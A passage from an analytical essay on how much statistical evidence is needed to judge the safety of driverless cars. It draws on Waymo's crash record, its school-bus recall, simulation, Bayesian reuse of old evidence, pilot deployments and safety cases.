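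Their objection is strongest when the driving software and the simulator are trained on the same recordings, because a road user missing from those recordings may then be missing from both. Waymo's world model partly avoids this problem because Genie 3 was trained on a very wide range of videos unrelated to the fleet. The simulator is therefore more likely to contain an unusual danger, but its simulated sensor data for that danger may still be inaccurate. Waymo has published no paired comparison of simulated and real sensor data that would show whether it is accurate.

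Waymo replied to the critics by citing its crash record over 127 million driverless miles, which is better evidence than simulation. The record suggests that a development process that relies heavily on simulation can produce a safe vehicle. But a simulator accurate enough to train software can still be too inaccurate to measure how rarely that software causes deaths.

### What simulation can contribute to a decision

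Simulation is most reliable for finding faults. A search for failures doesn't have to reproduce how often each situation occurs on real roads, and engineers can check a simulated crash on a test track before they act on it. If it is a false alarm, they have only lost some time. A failure that also occurs on the track could therefore be enough for a regulator to delay a launch, but a search that finds no failures should not be enough to approve one.

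Simulation is also good for comparing two versions of the software, because both can face exactly the same scenarios. Suppose that in 10,000 scenarios both versions crash in 50, only the old one crashes in another 50, and only the new one crashes in 10. Crashes have fallen from 100 to 60, and if the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would happen less than once in a million trials. Many of the simulator's errors affect both versions and largely cancel out. They do not cancel if the change involves something the simulator represents badly, as when a new neural network for the cameras has to cope with generated fog. Engineers also need to explain the 10 new crashes, even though the total fell.

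One way to estimate a crash rate is to base it on real driving and use simulation only to make the estimate more precise. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites a method called Sim2Val, which does this by pairing real and simulated results and applying a statistical technique called control variates. If the simulator predicts more hard braking on the paired drives than on a much larger set of simulated drives, those real drives were probably harder than usual, and the estimate from them should come down. If real and simulated results have a correlation of ρ and there are plenty of simulated drives, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. For the same precision, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the road miles needed by about four-fifths, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces them by only a quarter.

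A poor simulator makes the method less useful but does not distort the answer, as long as the simulated drives cover the same mix of conditions as the real ones. The method works for events common enough to appear in the paired drives, such as hard braking, but not for deaths, because a company with no fatal crashes in its paired drives cannot measure the correlation.

A simulated death rate could count as some evidence if the company had measured how often the main kinds of encounter occur, reproduced real failures on a track, and reported the combined uncertainty. A regulator could also test the simulator by comparing its forecasts with actual crashes. Waymo's vehicles have about 34 injury crashes in every 50 million miles, which is roughly a quarter's driving. Before the next quarter begins, the company could publish a prediction broken down by city and type of crash. If the simulator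 predicted 34 crashes and 60 happened, the error would be far too large to explain by chance. Repeatedly accurate predictions, especially for cities the company had just entered, would justify some trust in the simulator's estimates for rarer crashes.

Even a good simulation can estimate the risk only from the dangers included in its model. An upper limit on the risk from other dangers still has to come from real driving, and a new service has too few road miles to provide more than a loose one. Good simulation results could therefore justify starting with a few vehicles on slow streets, but not with a thousand vehicles.

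## Whether past evidence holds after the software, the place or the supervision changes

A crash record covers the software versions that produced it and the streets where they drove, but a decision to deploy concerns the next version and often a new place. The current version alone has driven too few miles to measure how often rare crashes happen, and an assessor who adds miles from earlier versions has to assume that the versions are alike.

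A single software version may cover few miles before the company replaces it. Waymo deployed its release of 20 August 2025 broadly in mid-September and had replaced it in every car by 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported. The release was therefore in wide use for roughly 18 million miles. The table gives the expected number of crashes over that distance.

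| Outcome | At the human rate | At Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 68 | 12 |
| Serious injury or death | 4 | 0.2 |
| Death | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Eighteen million miles is enough to detect a large change in the rate of injury crashes, but usually not a small one. If a software release doubled Waymo's rate, the company would see about 24 injury crashes over that distance instead of 12, and a standard test would detect the change about 87% of the time. It would detect a 20% increase only about one time in seven. The distance is too short to judge the risk of deaths, since even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would probably have none.

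### Waymo's reason for pooling its versions

Waymo gives several reasons for combining all its driverless miles. Splitting them would reduce statistical power. Recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Safety researchers also routinely combine different versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and even combine data from different manufacturers.

Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and 271.3 million by June 2026, so four-fifths of the total is from the last 18 months. But 18 months is a long time for software that changes every few weeks. Suppose the latest release has driven 18 million of the 271.3 million miles and causes serious crashes at ten times the rate of earlier releases. The expected number of serious crashes would rise from 3 to about 5, compared with 58 for human drivers. Waymo could still report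 92% fewer serious crashes, and nobody could detect the problem from that figure.

The comparison with emergency braking works for Waymo's question of whether its cars have reduced crashes so far. Waymo assesses the safety of each candidate release separately, against acceptance criteria, before deploying it.

The pooled record is some evidence about that approval process, since the releases it let through have a very good safety record on average. However, the sample size for judging the process is the number of releases, not miles. If a company had approved 30 releases and none had turned out seriously worse than the one before, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of its releases are bad.

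### The assumption that the new version is no worse

An assessor can give the old version's miles partial weight, depending on how similar the old and new versions are likely to be. Zhao and colleagues show how to do this with conservative Bayesian inference, using a joint prior that assigns probabilities to combinations of the death rates before and after the change.

The assessor has to justify two beliefs. With confidence θ, the old version meets the engineering goal ε, a hundredth of the human death rate. With confidence φ, the new version is no worse than the old one. The claim to test is that the new version's death rate is no higher than p, the human rate. If nobody has died, the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs has only three possibilities:

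| Possibility | Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both just fail the claim | p | p | 1 − θ |
| The old one is nearly perfect and the new one just fails | 10⁻¹⁵ | p | 1 − φ |

Clean miles on the old version count against the second possibility but not the third, because a nearly perfect old version would have produced them too. It follows that old miles alone can never guarantee more confidence than

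(θ + φ − 1) / θ

With θ = 0.9, this ceiling is about 99% if the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, and 78% if the assessor is 80% sure.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in that version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million. By the same formula, if the old version's record were as long as Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the new version would still need about 160 million miles at 80% certainty.

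The new version needs 170 million miles when its good predecessor needed only 69 million, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version itself but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor who can justify the strong belief directly for the new version should use it. If the old version's clean record grows very long, the requirement even rises slightly, because such a record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good and so would have been easy to make worse.

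### How much a winter of driving is worth in summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a change of season. The software and the city stay the same, but evidence from autumn and winter has to support a claim about spring and summer. They count scenarios instead of miles and represent each season by how often each scenario occurs, so the same vehicle can have a different chance of failure in different seasons.

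In one example, an assessor is testing the claim that a self-driving vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Because 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Before these tests, the assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. By one estimate, those winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

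The 84.4% appears to be too high. The stated beliefs allow the 20% of doubt about summer to lie just above the one-in-1,000 limit, and in that case 200 clean scenarios guarantee only 82.7%. The ratio of 1,000 to 120 is therefore best treated as a rough illustration. The more robust result is that the benefit of old evidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's beliefs, not on the amount of evidence.

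The result therefore depends heavily on the 90%, and fewer adverse scenarios are not enough to justify that figure. Suppose the vehicle fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 100,000. Its failure rate would fall by a third in summer. But if 1% of summer scenarios involve something new, such as children playing in the spray of a fire hydrant, and the vehicle fails in one in 100 of those, its failure rate is higher in summer than in winter. The calculation cannot reveal this, because the assessor has already assumed that it is unlikely.

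Other industries rely on similar assumptions. European railways assess whether a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American medical-device rules require "substantial equivalence". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules do not specify how much the old evidence should then count. Their paper leaves software updates to future work, though the 2020 version of the method already covers such updates.

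### The school-bus repair

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's attempt to make its cars obey this law is a good test of claims that a car is "no worse than before" and that a problem is "fixed".

Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. According to the recall report, the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. The feature was old and had not caused this before the predictions changed. Because a change to one part of the software can make another part dangerous, engineers can't assume that only the part they edited needs testing.

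Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. In October its engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo driving around a bus while children were getting off.

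On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it had updated every affected car by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

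By then the Austin school district had counted another violation. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations that school year as of 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). It had asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

More incidents followed, including the one on 12 January 2026 in which a car in Austin passed a school bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also mentions an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports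 another that happened on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall worked, and opening one is not a finding that the recall failed. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

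### Did the repair work?

The fault that Waymo described probably didn't explain all the violations, so even a complete repair might not have stopped its cars from passing school buses. The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had counted 20 by the start of December. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, three months before the faulty release. The January incident had a different cause, since the car stopped correctly but a person gave it the wrong answer.

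NHTSA's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. The year from the fix to the query contained about 35 school weeks, and by June the fleet was driving nearly twice as many miles a week. If there had been 40 incidents, 15 before the fix and 25 after, the weekly number would have fallen by more than half, and the number per mile by even more. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real total is not public.

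A proper test would count encounters with stopped buses. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). If the number is 3,000, the 12 citations in seven weeks are about one per 1,800 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, Waymo would need about 54,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 18 school weeks. Waymo went about 20 school weeks without a citation, from late March to early November.

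So Waymo would narrowly meet the standard if every encounter had been observed, but a citation requires a witness or a camera. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing the violations happen. Waymo's own recordings could resolve most of this uncertainty because they cover every encounter in every city, but the company hasn't published the number of encounters or violations.

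In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes, because the Austin school district had already reported five incidents in November 2025 after an earlier update. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars had been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the school-bus law, which contradicts Waymo's claim to be better. Neither Koopman nor Waymo has published enough data to check these claims.

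He also notes that only 2% of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. A company's fix should prevent more repeat offenses than a fine does, because it reaches every car at once, but if the fix doesn't work, every car can repeat the offense.

Koopman's strongest point is that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new software would respond to school buses. Waymo stated in its recall report that the behaviour was new. None of the incidents in the report led to a collision, so the crash record could not have revealed the problem, and Waymo's average injury rate may have been excellent throughout.

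### Moving to new cities, freeways and snow

Waymo's record in other cities was only a partial guide to its safety in Los Angeles. In Phoenix, the Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta together, its cars had about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate they would have had 41 in Los Angeles, but they had about 58, or roughly 40% more. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Human drivers would have had about 167 over the same distance, so the other cities' results were enough to predict that Waymo would be much safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but not to predict its crash rate.

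This is encouraging for the next warm city with similar streets. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

Waymo's average safety advantage would change on freeways even if its software avoided each type of crash just as well there, because the mix of crashes is different. Much of the advantage comes from intersections, which freeways don't have. Waymo's injury crashes are 97% below the human benchmark for single-vehicle crashes and 82% below it for sideswipes and similar crashes, but only 48% below it for rear-end crashes. If those three types made up 15%, 25% and 60% of freeway injury crashes, the overall reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. That calculation assumes the software copes equally well at 65 miles per hour, which the construction-zone recall gives good reason to doubt. At that speed, the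 software has less time to react, and a crash at full speed involves nearly seven times as much energy as one at 25.

Waymo says that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark provides a record of driving in snow that could be adjusted. The "no worse than before" method can't fill this gap, since hardly anyone would claim that a snowy street is no worse than a dry one. If θ is 0.9 and the assessor's confidence in that claim is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence from the formula is zero, however far the vehicle has driven.

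Snow miles also accumulate slowly. A hundred cars that each drove 100 miles a day on 30 snowy days would cover 300,000 miles in a winter. Human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance, at the benchmark rate for Waymo's present cities, so a winter without any would prove almost nothing. A company can learn more from those days by measuring how far away its sensors detect objects and how long its cars take to stop.

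### Miles driven with someone ready to take over

Before a company removes the human driver, its vehicles usually drive with a person who can take control. Engineers call each takeover a disengagement. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and their number tends to fall as the software improves, but Zhao and colleagues argue against treating this trend as a measure of safety.

The number of driver takeovers depends on the driver as well as the software. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and a trusting one may miss a real danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, the driver has less to do and may react more slowly when a takeover is needed. The invented figures below, per million miles, illustrate what can happen if every uncorrected mistake leads to a crash.

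| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the software | 100 | 50 |
| Mistakes the driver corrects | 99 | 47 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 200 | 50 |
| Total takeovers | 299 | 97 |
| Crashes | 1 | 3 |

Takeovers fall by two-thirds while crashes triple. The software has improved, but it would still crash 50 times per million miles without the driver, and that rate can't be determined from the number of takeovers or crashes.

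Another weakness of a falling trend is that it describes the average effect of past updates, and the latest one may have made things worse. A forecast based on the trend will not reflect this until failures start. Zhao and colleagues earlier fitted such forecasts to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data, and they consider them useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

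Crash rates from supervised driving have a similar problem. If supervised cars crash at a rate r and the driver prevents a share s of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, the software's own rate is

r / (1 − s)

Suppose supervised cars have one major collision per 5 million miles. If drivers prevent 90% of the collisions that would otherwise happen, the software alone would have one per 500,000 miles. If they prevent 99%, it would have one per 50,000 miles. The supervised crash rate is the same in both cases, so the share of collisions that drivers prevent has to be estimated from other evidence.

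Tesla's move from supervised to driverless service depends on whether evidence gathered under supervision still holds without it. The company's case for its software rests largely on the billions of miles its customers have driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Tesla says that these customers have far fewer major collisions per mile than the average American driver. It opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and later began offering rides without one.

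Tesla's supervised miles are valuable for finding faults, and they cover freeways, snow and thousands of towns where Waymo has never driven. They show that the software and an attentive owner can work well together, but they do not give a crash rate for the software alone. Customers also choose when to turn the system on, so these miles may leave out the hardest driving. However, a driverless taxi can stay in an area its developer has tested and drive more cautiously than an owner would tolerate, so its crash rate could be lower than the supervised figures suggest.

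Only driverless miles can show whether Tesla's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and for injury crashes it would not take many. Waymo's benchmark for Austin puts human drivers at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla's driverless cars had half that rate, about 8 million miles would give the company a good chance of showing that they are safer. The 1,507 cars that Tesla has registered for driverless operation in Texas would cover that distance in under two months if each drove 100 miles a day. Tesla has not published its driverless mileage, so no one else can make the comparison.

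### What to show again after a change

Some of what an assessor knows about a vehicle still holds after a software update. If engineers have not changed the brakes, sensors or separate backup system, these are still the parts they tested, although the new software may activate the backup in situations it has never handled before. A good record over many releases is also a reason to trust the company's approval process, and so to start with more confidence in its next release than in a new company's.

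The company has to show again how the whole vehicle behaves, including in situations that seem unrelated to the update. Engineers changing a prediction method in August 2025 would not have expected to break the vehicle's response to school buses, but a standing set of school-bus tests might have caught the problem. The company can then install the update on part of the fleet and compare it with the old version on the same streets in the same weeks, so that differences in place and season don't affect the result. Injury crashes are too rare for a quick comparison, so the company needs to compare common events where the correct behavior is clear, such as staying stopped for a school bus until its stop arm retracts.

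The company and the regulator should agree in advance on what would show that a repair worked, for example 54,000 recorded encounters with stopped school buses and no violation. Until the cars reach that number, the company could keep them away from school buses. Austin's school district asked Waymo not to drive from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or routing them around buses whose positions are available online.

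A company that expands to a similar city can reuse most of its evidence about the software, provided it checks local laws, road markings and hazards before relying on the claim that its vehicles are no worse than before. If it expands to freeways or snow, it needs new evidence from the start, even when the software is unchanged. When it removes the human driver, it can keep its list of known faults and what it has learned about its sensors, but its count of driverless miles starts at zero.

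## Deciding whether to deploy when the risk is not fully known

A regulator must decide whether a company's cars may carry passengers even when the company has just removed its human drivers and has no driverless record. Even after Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, the rate of fatal crashes remains uncertain. The decision therefore depends partly on how safe a car has to be and how much doubt a regulator should accept.

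### Rival standards of acceptable risk

Under the most familiar standard, a fleet passes if it does less harm per mile than the average human driver would have done on the same roads.

A stricter standard is to match a careful and competent driver. The draft of a new United Nations regulation required driverless systems to perform at least that well, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In the earlier example, attentive drivers crashed at 53% of the average rate, so a fleet that crashed only 10% less than average would still crash far more often than they do.

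The same draft requires freedom from unreasonable risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how large the danger is and what the company could do about it. If a company could remove a fault cheaply and doesn't, the risk from that fault is arguably unreasonable even if its fleet rarely crashes.

Finally, a regulator could require that no group of road users be worse off than it is with human drivers. The invented figures below show how a fleet can be much safer overall and still fail this requirement.

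| People injured per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 270 | 80 |
| Walking | 20 | 10 |
| Cycling | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 300 | 105 |

This fleet injures 65% fewer people than human drivers do, but 50% more cyclists. If it injures more cyclists because the cars pass them too closely, it also drives worse than a careful person would in that situation. If a simple software change would give cyclists more room, the risk to them is also unreasonable.

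Waymo's school-bus violations did not show up in its injury rate, but a careful driver stops for a school bus, and the people at risk were children. Federal officials already look beyond crash rates. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called it unacceptable for driverless cars to get in the way of emergency crews, who don't bring extra people to move them.

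The group standard is the hardest to show that a fleet meets. Even for Waymo, the evidence about cyclists depends on the choice of human benchmark. Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a fleet exactly matched human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator tested each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one group would appear worse off 64% of the time. The standard seems more useful as a reason to investigate than as a condition of launch, and only for a few groups that the regulator names beforehand.

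### The argument against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, makes the best-known case for early deployment. It compares selling self-driving cars to the public once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people replace their cars, how fast the technology improves, how much people drive and other factors. In the short term, earlier deployment saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

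RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and says that this had no influence on the study.)

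The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

D × s × g

where D is the number of deaths there would be with human drivers only, s is the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and g is how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 1% of the miles and are 10% safer save 37 lives. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. Almost all of the benefit comes in the later years, so early deployment is valuable mainly because it brings those years forward.

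The argument for early deployment has four premises: self-driving cars are already somewhat safer than human drivers, using them makes them improve faster, the public will tolerate their crashes, and the decision should be judged by total harm.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody can verify before deployment that a self-driving car's death rate is 10% lower than that of human drivers. By the formula in RAND's earlier study, that would take about 22 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged in the RAND article that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A 10% reduction in injury crashes is easier to show. At the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, it would take about 65 million miles, but accumulating that many driverless miles would itself require a sizable deployment.

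The arithmetic also depends little on this premise. If the first cars were 50% more dangerous than people and drove 1% of the miles, they would cause 185 extra deaths a year, far fewer than the 26,600 lives saved later. Someone who cared only about total deaths, and was sure the cars would improve with use, would have a reason to release cars that were worse than human drivers. Kalra and Groves don't propose this. Most people would reject it, which suggests that people care about more than total deaths.

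The claim that deployment speeds improvement has some support, since crashes and near misses on real roads reveal faults that nobody had identified. But Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without clearly falling. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones shows that this is a practical concern.

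It is also unclear how much the cars must be used in order to improve. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles, or less than 0.002% of the distance Americans drive in a year. By the Institute's figures, its injury crash rate was already 81% below that of human drivers. So a small fleet came close to RAND's strict thresholds, at least for injuries and in a few warm cities. If that also holds for deaths and for other places, waiting for much safer cars might take two years instead of 20, and perhaps a tenth as many people would die because of the wait. Waymo did improve on public roads, however, so its history still supports starting early, though it doesn't show that the first deployment has to be large.

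Public tolerance matters because one shocking crash could stop the whole industry. If an early launch had a 30% chance of causing a ten-year backlash, the expected delay would be three years, which is much better than waiting 20 years for nearly perfect cars but worse than waiting two. Nobody knows the real probability. Kalra concluded that the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The public will have to accept some deaths whether the cars are launched early or late, because even cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would still be involved in about 3,000 deaths a year.

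The premise about total harm raises a question of fairness. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car this year did not agree to take part and gains nothing from lives saved in 2060. Supporters of early deployment can reply that human drivers also endanger people who never agreed to it, and that a ban has victims too, although nobody can name them. A strict rule that no group may be worse off can greatly increase total harm. With the invented fleet above, keeping the cars off the road for 100 million miles would spare five cyclists but lead to 195 more people being injured overall. It would be better to let the cars drive where there are few cyclists while the company fixes the problem.

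The study therefore makes a strong case against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one for selling an unproven system to everyone, because both policies it compares end in mass sales and neither begins with a small trial.

### A pilot of 50 million miles

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system has half the human crash rate and a 10% chance that it has three times that rate. The expected rate is

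0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75

of the human one. On the average-driver standard, the regulator should approve it. Yet 40% of the expected harm comes from the one-in-ten possibility that the system is bad, and a pilot could reveal whether it is.

| Crashes in 50 million miles | Human drivers | If the rate is half | If the rate is triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 10.5 | about 5 | about 32 |
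| Death | 1.1 | about 0.6 | 3.3 |

Counting serious-injury crashes almost always distinguishes a good system from a bad one. If the regulator ends the pilot at the 14th such crash, it will wrongly stop a good system about once in 900 pilots and pass a bad one about once in 6,000. Fatal crashes are much less reliable. Ending the pilot at the second fatal crash would stop a good system 11% of the time and pass a bad one 16% of the time.

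A small launch limits the harm a bad fleet can do while people investigate its crashes. A bad fleet would reach its 14th serious crash after about 22 million miles whatever its size. A large fleet would get there sooner, but it would also have more crashes before anyone could act. If it takes two months to collect the reports and act on them, a bad fleet that drives a billion miles a year will have about another 105 serious crashes in that time, 70 more than human drivers would have had. One that drives 50 million miles a year will have about five, which is three or four more than human drivers would have had. A small fleet is also easier to withdraw, because fewer people depend on it.

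The example is easy because it allows only two possibilities, which are far apart. If the system were instead either 5% better than people or 20% worse, the pilot would produce about 10 or 13 serious crashes, too small a difference to tell which was true. The example also assumes that deaths are proportional to serious injuries, so it would not account for a rare fault that is usually fatal.

A next stage of 500 million miles would begin to test directly whether the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would average 11 over that distance, and a fleet with half their rate would average 5.5. Five or fewer would be fairly convincing evidence that the fleet is safer, since a fleet no better than human drivers would have so few only about 4% of the time. But even a fleet with half the human rate would have only slightly more than an even chance of that result.

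### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and his co-authors use the term *confidence bootstrapping* for a deployment in which each period of safe driving justifies more driving in the next. Their method gives a lower limit on the chance that the fleet will get through its next period without a mishap caused by its own driving software. It does not estimate a crash rate.

The assessor starts with a probability P that the vehicle has no fault that could cause a mishap. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden in all the driving so far. If the next period is k times as long as the past one, the chance of a mishap in it, given a clean record, is

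(1 − P)(x − x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows how often the fault occurs (x), so the method uses the value of x that gives the highest risk. A frequent fault would already have appeared, and a very rare one would probably not appear in the next period either, so the risk is highest somewhere in between.

With P = 0.9 and k = 3, the risk is at most about 5%. A company with 1 million clean miles could drive 3 million more at that level of risk. If each stage is clean, it could then drive another 12 million, and then 48 million. The risk over the whole sequence, however long, never exceeds 10%, because the assessor was 90% sure from the start that there was no fault.

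That 90% is hard to justify for a car that depends on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible for a vehicle with a simple safety monitor in a mine or a factory, but not for one in city traffic. For road vehicles they replace it with a belief that the accident rate is below a small limit. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres and will accept a 10% chance of a mishap at each step. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 car-months, the company may drive 39 more, which would take nine cars a little over four months. The approximation works only for about the first 100 car-months, because after that even the small accident rate adds noticeably to the risk.

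A growing fleet uses up its permitted miles faster. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size earns five more years with every clean year. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, one clean year justifies only about 17 more months, because

√(k + 1) − 1 = 1.45

If a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, the period it can be confident about immediately falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 years. A permit based on this method should therefore limit the number of miles driven rather than the number of months.

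The method works only if the vehicle and its use stay the same, future trips resemble past ones, and mishaps are roughly independent. Waymo updates its software too often to meet the first condition, so its early miles would count only if someone showed that later versions were no worse. A change in driving conditions causes a similar problem, although the old evidence can still be useful. In the winter and summer example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 500 clean winter scenarios raise confidence in summer safety above its starting value before any summer driving.

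The method also assumes that there have been no mishaps, so a single one destroys the confidence it has built. That is reasonable in the first 100,000 kilometres, when a serious accident would be alarming, but unreasonable for a large fleet, in which even a very safe system will eventually crash. By most definitions, it was a mishap when a Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Bootstrapping is therefore best suited to the first cars on the road, and a larger fleet needs limits based on the number of crashes, as in the pilot.

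### Writing doubt into a safety case

An assessor should find the reasons for a starting belief, such as 80% or 90%, in the company's safety case. Past failures suggest that good engineering practice alone does not justify a very high starting belief. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

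Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence science laboratory. In these templates, a "side claim" explains why the narrower claims are enough to support the main one, and any claim without support counts as an assumption. For Waymo, one assumption might have been that remote staff can answer requests within a minute. Writing that down lets a reviewer ask what happens in a power cut.

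The templates also record *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold. Suppose a company claims that its cars stop for school buses and supports this with track tests. A video of one of its cars passing a stopped bus is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. The discovery that every test used an empty road is an *undercutting* defeater, because it makes the tests weak evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false. The company has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a change to the car or a narrower claim.

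People are bad at finding flaws in their own arguments, so the person reviewing the safety argument should be someone whose job does not depend on the launch. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to refute the safety claim, and they held workshops where outside experts looked for reasons to doubt the argument. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good engineering and independent checks, including statistical testing, so that one can partly make up for a weakness in the other.

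After launch, the company can measure whether each assumption stays within a limit set in advance. If the longest wait for remote help passes one minute, for example, the assumption has failed and the company has to revise the safety case, whether or not anyone was hurt. Some claims are harder to check. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, that does not show the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers then have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, and the result depends on their simulation.

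### Can confidence in an argument have a number?

Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence in a safety case "very much a research topic". In many situations, they say, all people can do is answer the defeaters (possible objections to the safety case) until they judge that no serious doubt remains.

Reviewers can calculate their confidence in a safety case, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true and a reviewer is 99% confident in each. The probability that all 20 are true is 82% if errors in the claims are independent, 80% if they never coincide, and 99% if they always do. To choose among these figures, the reviewer would have to know how the errors are related, and the 99% confidence in each claim is itself a judgement. The calculation also leaves out any claim that the case should have included but didn't.

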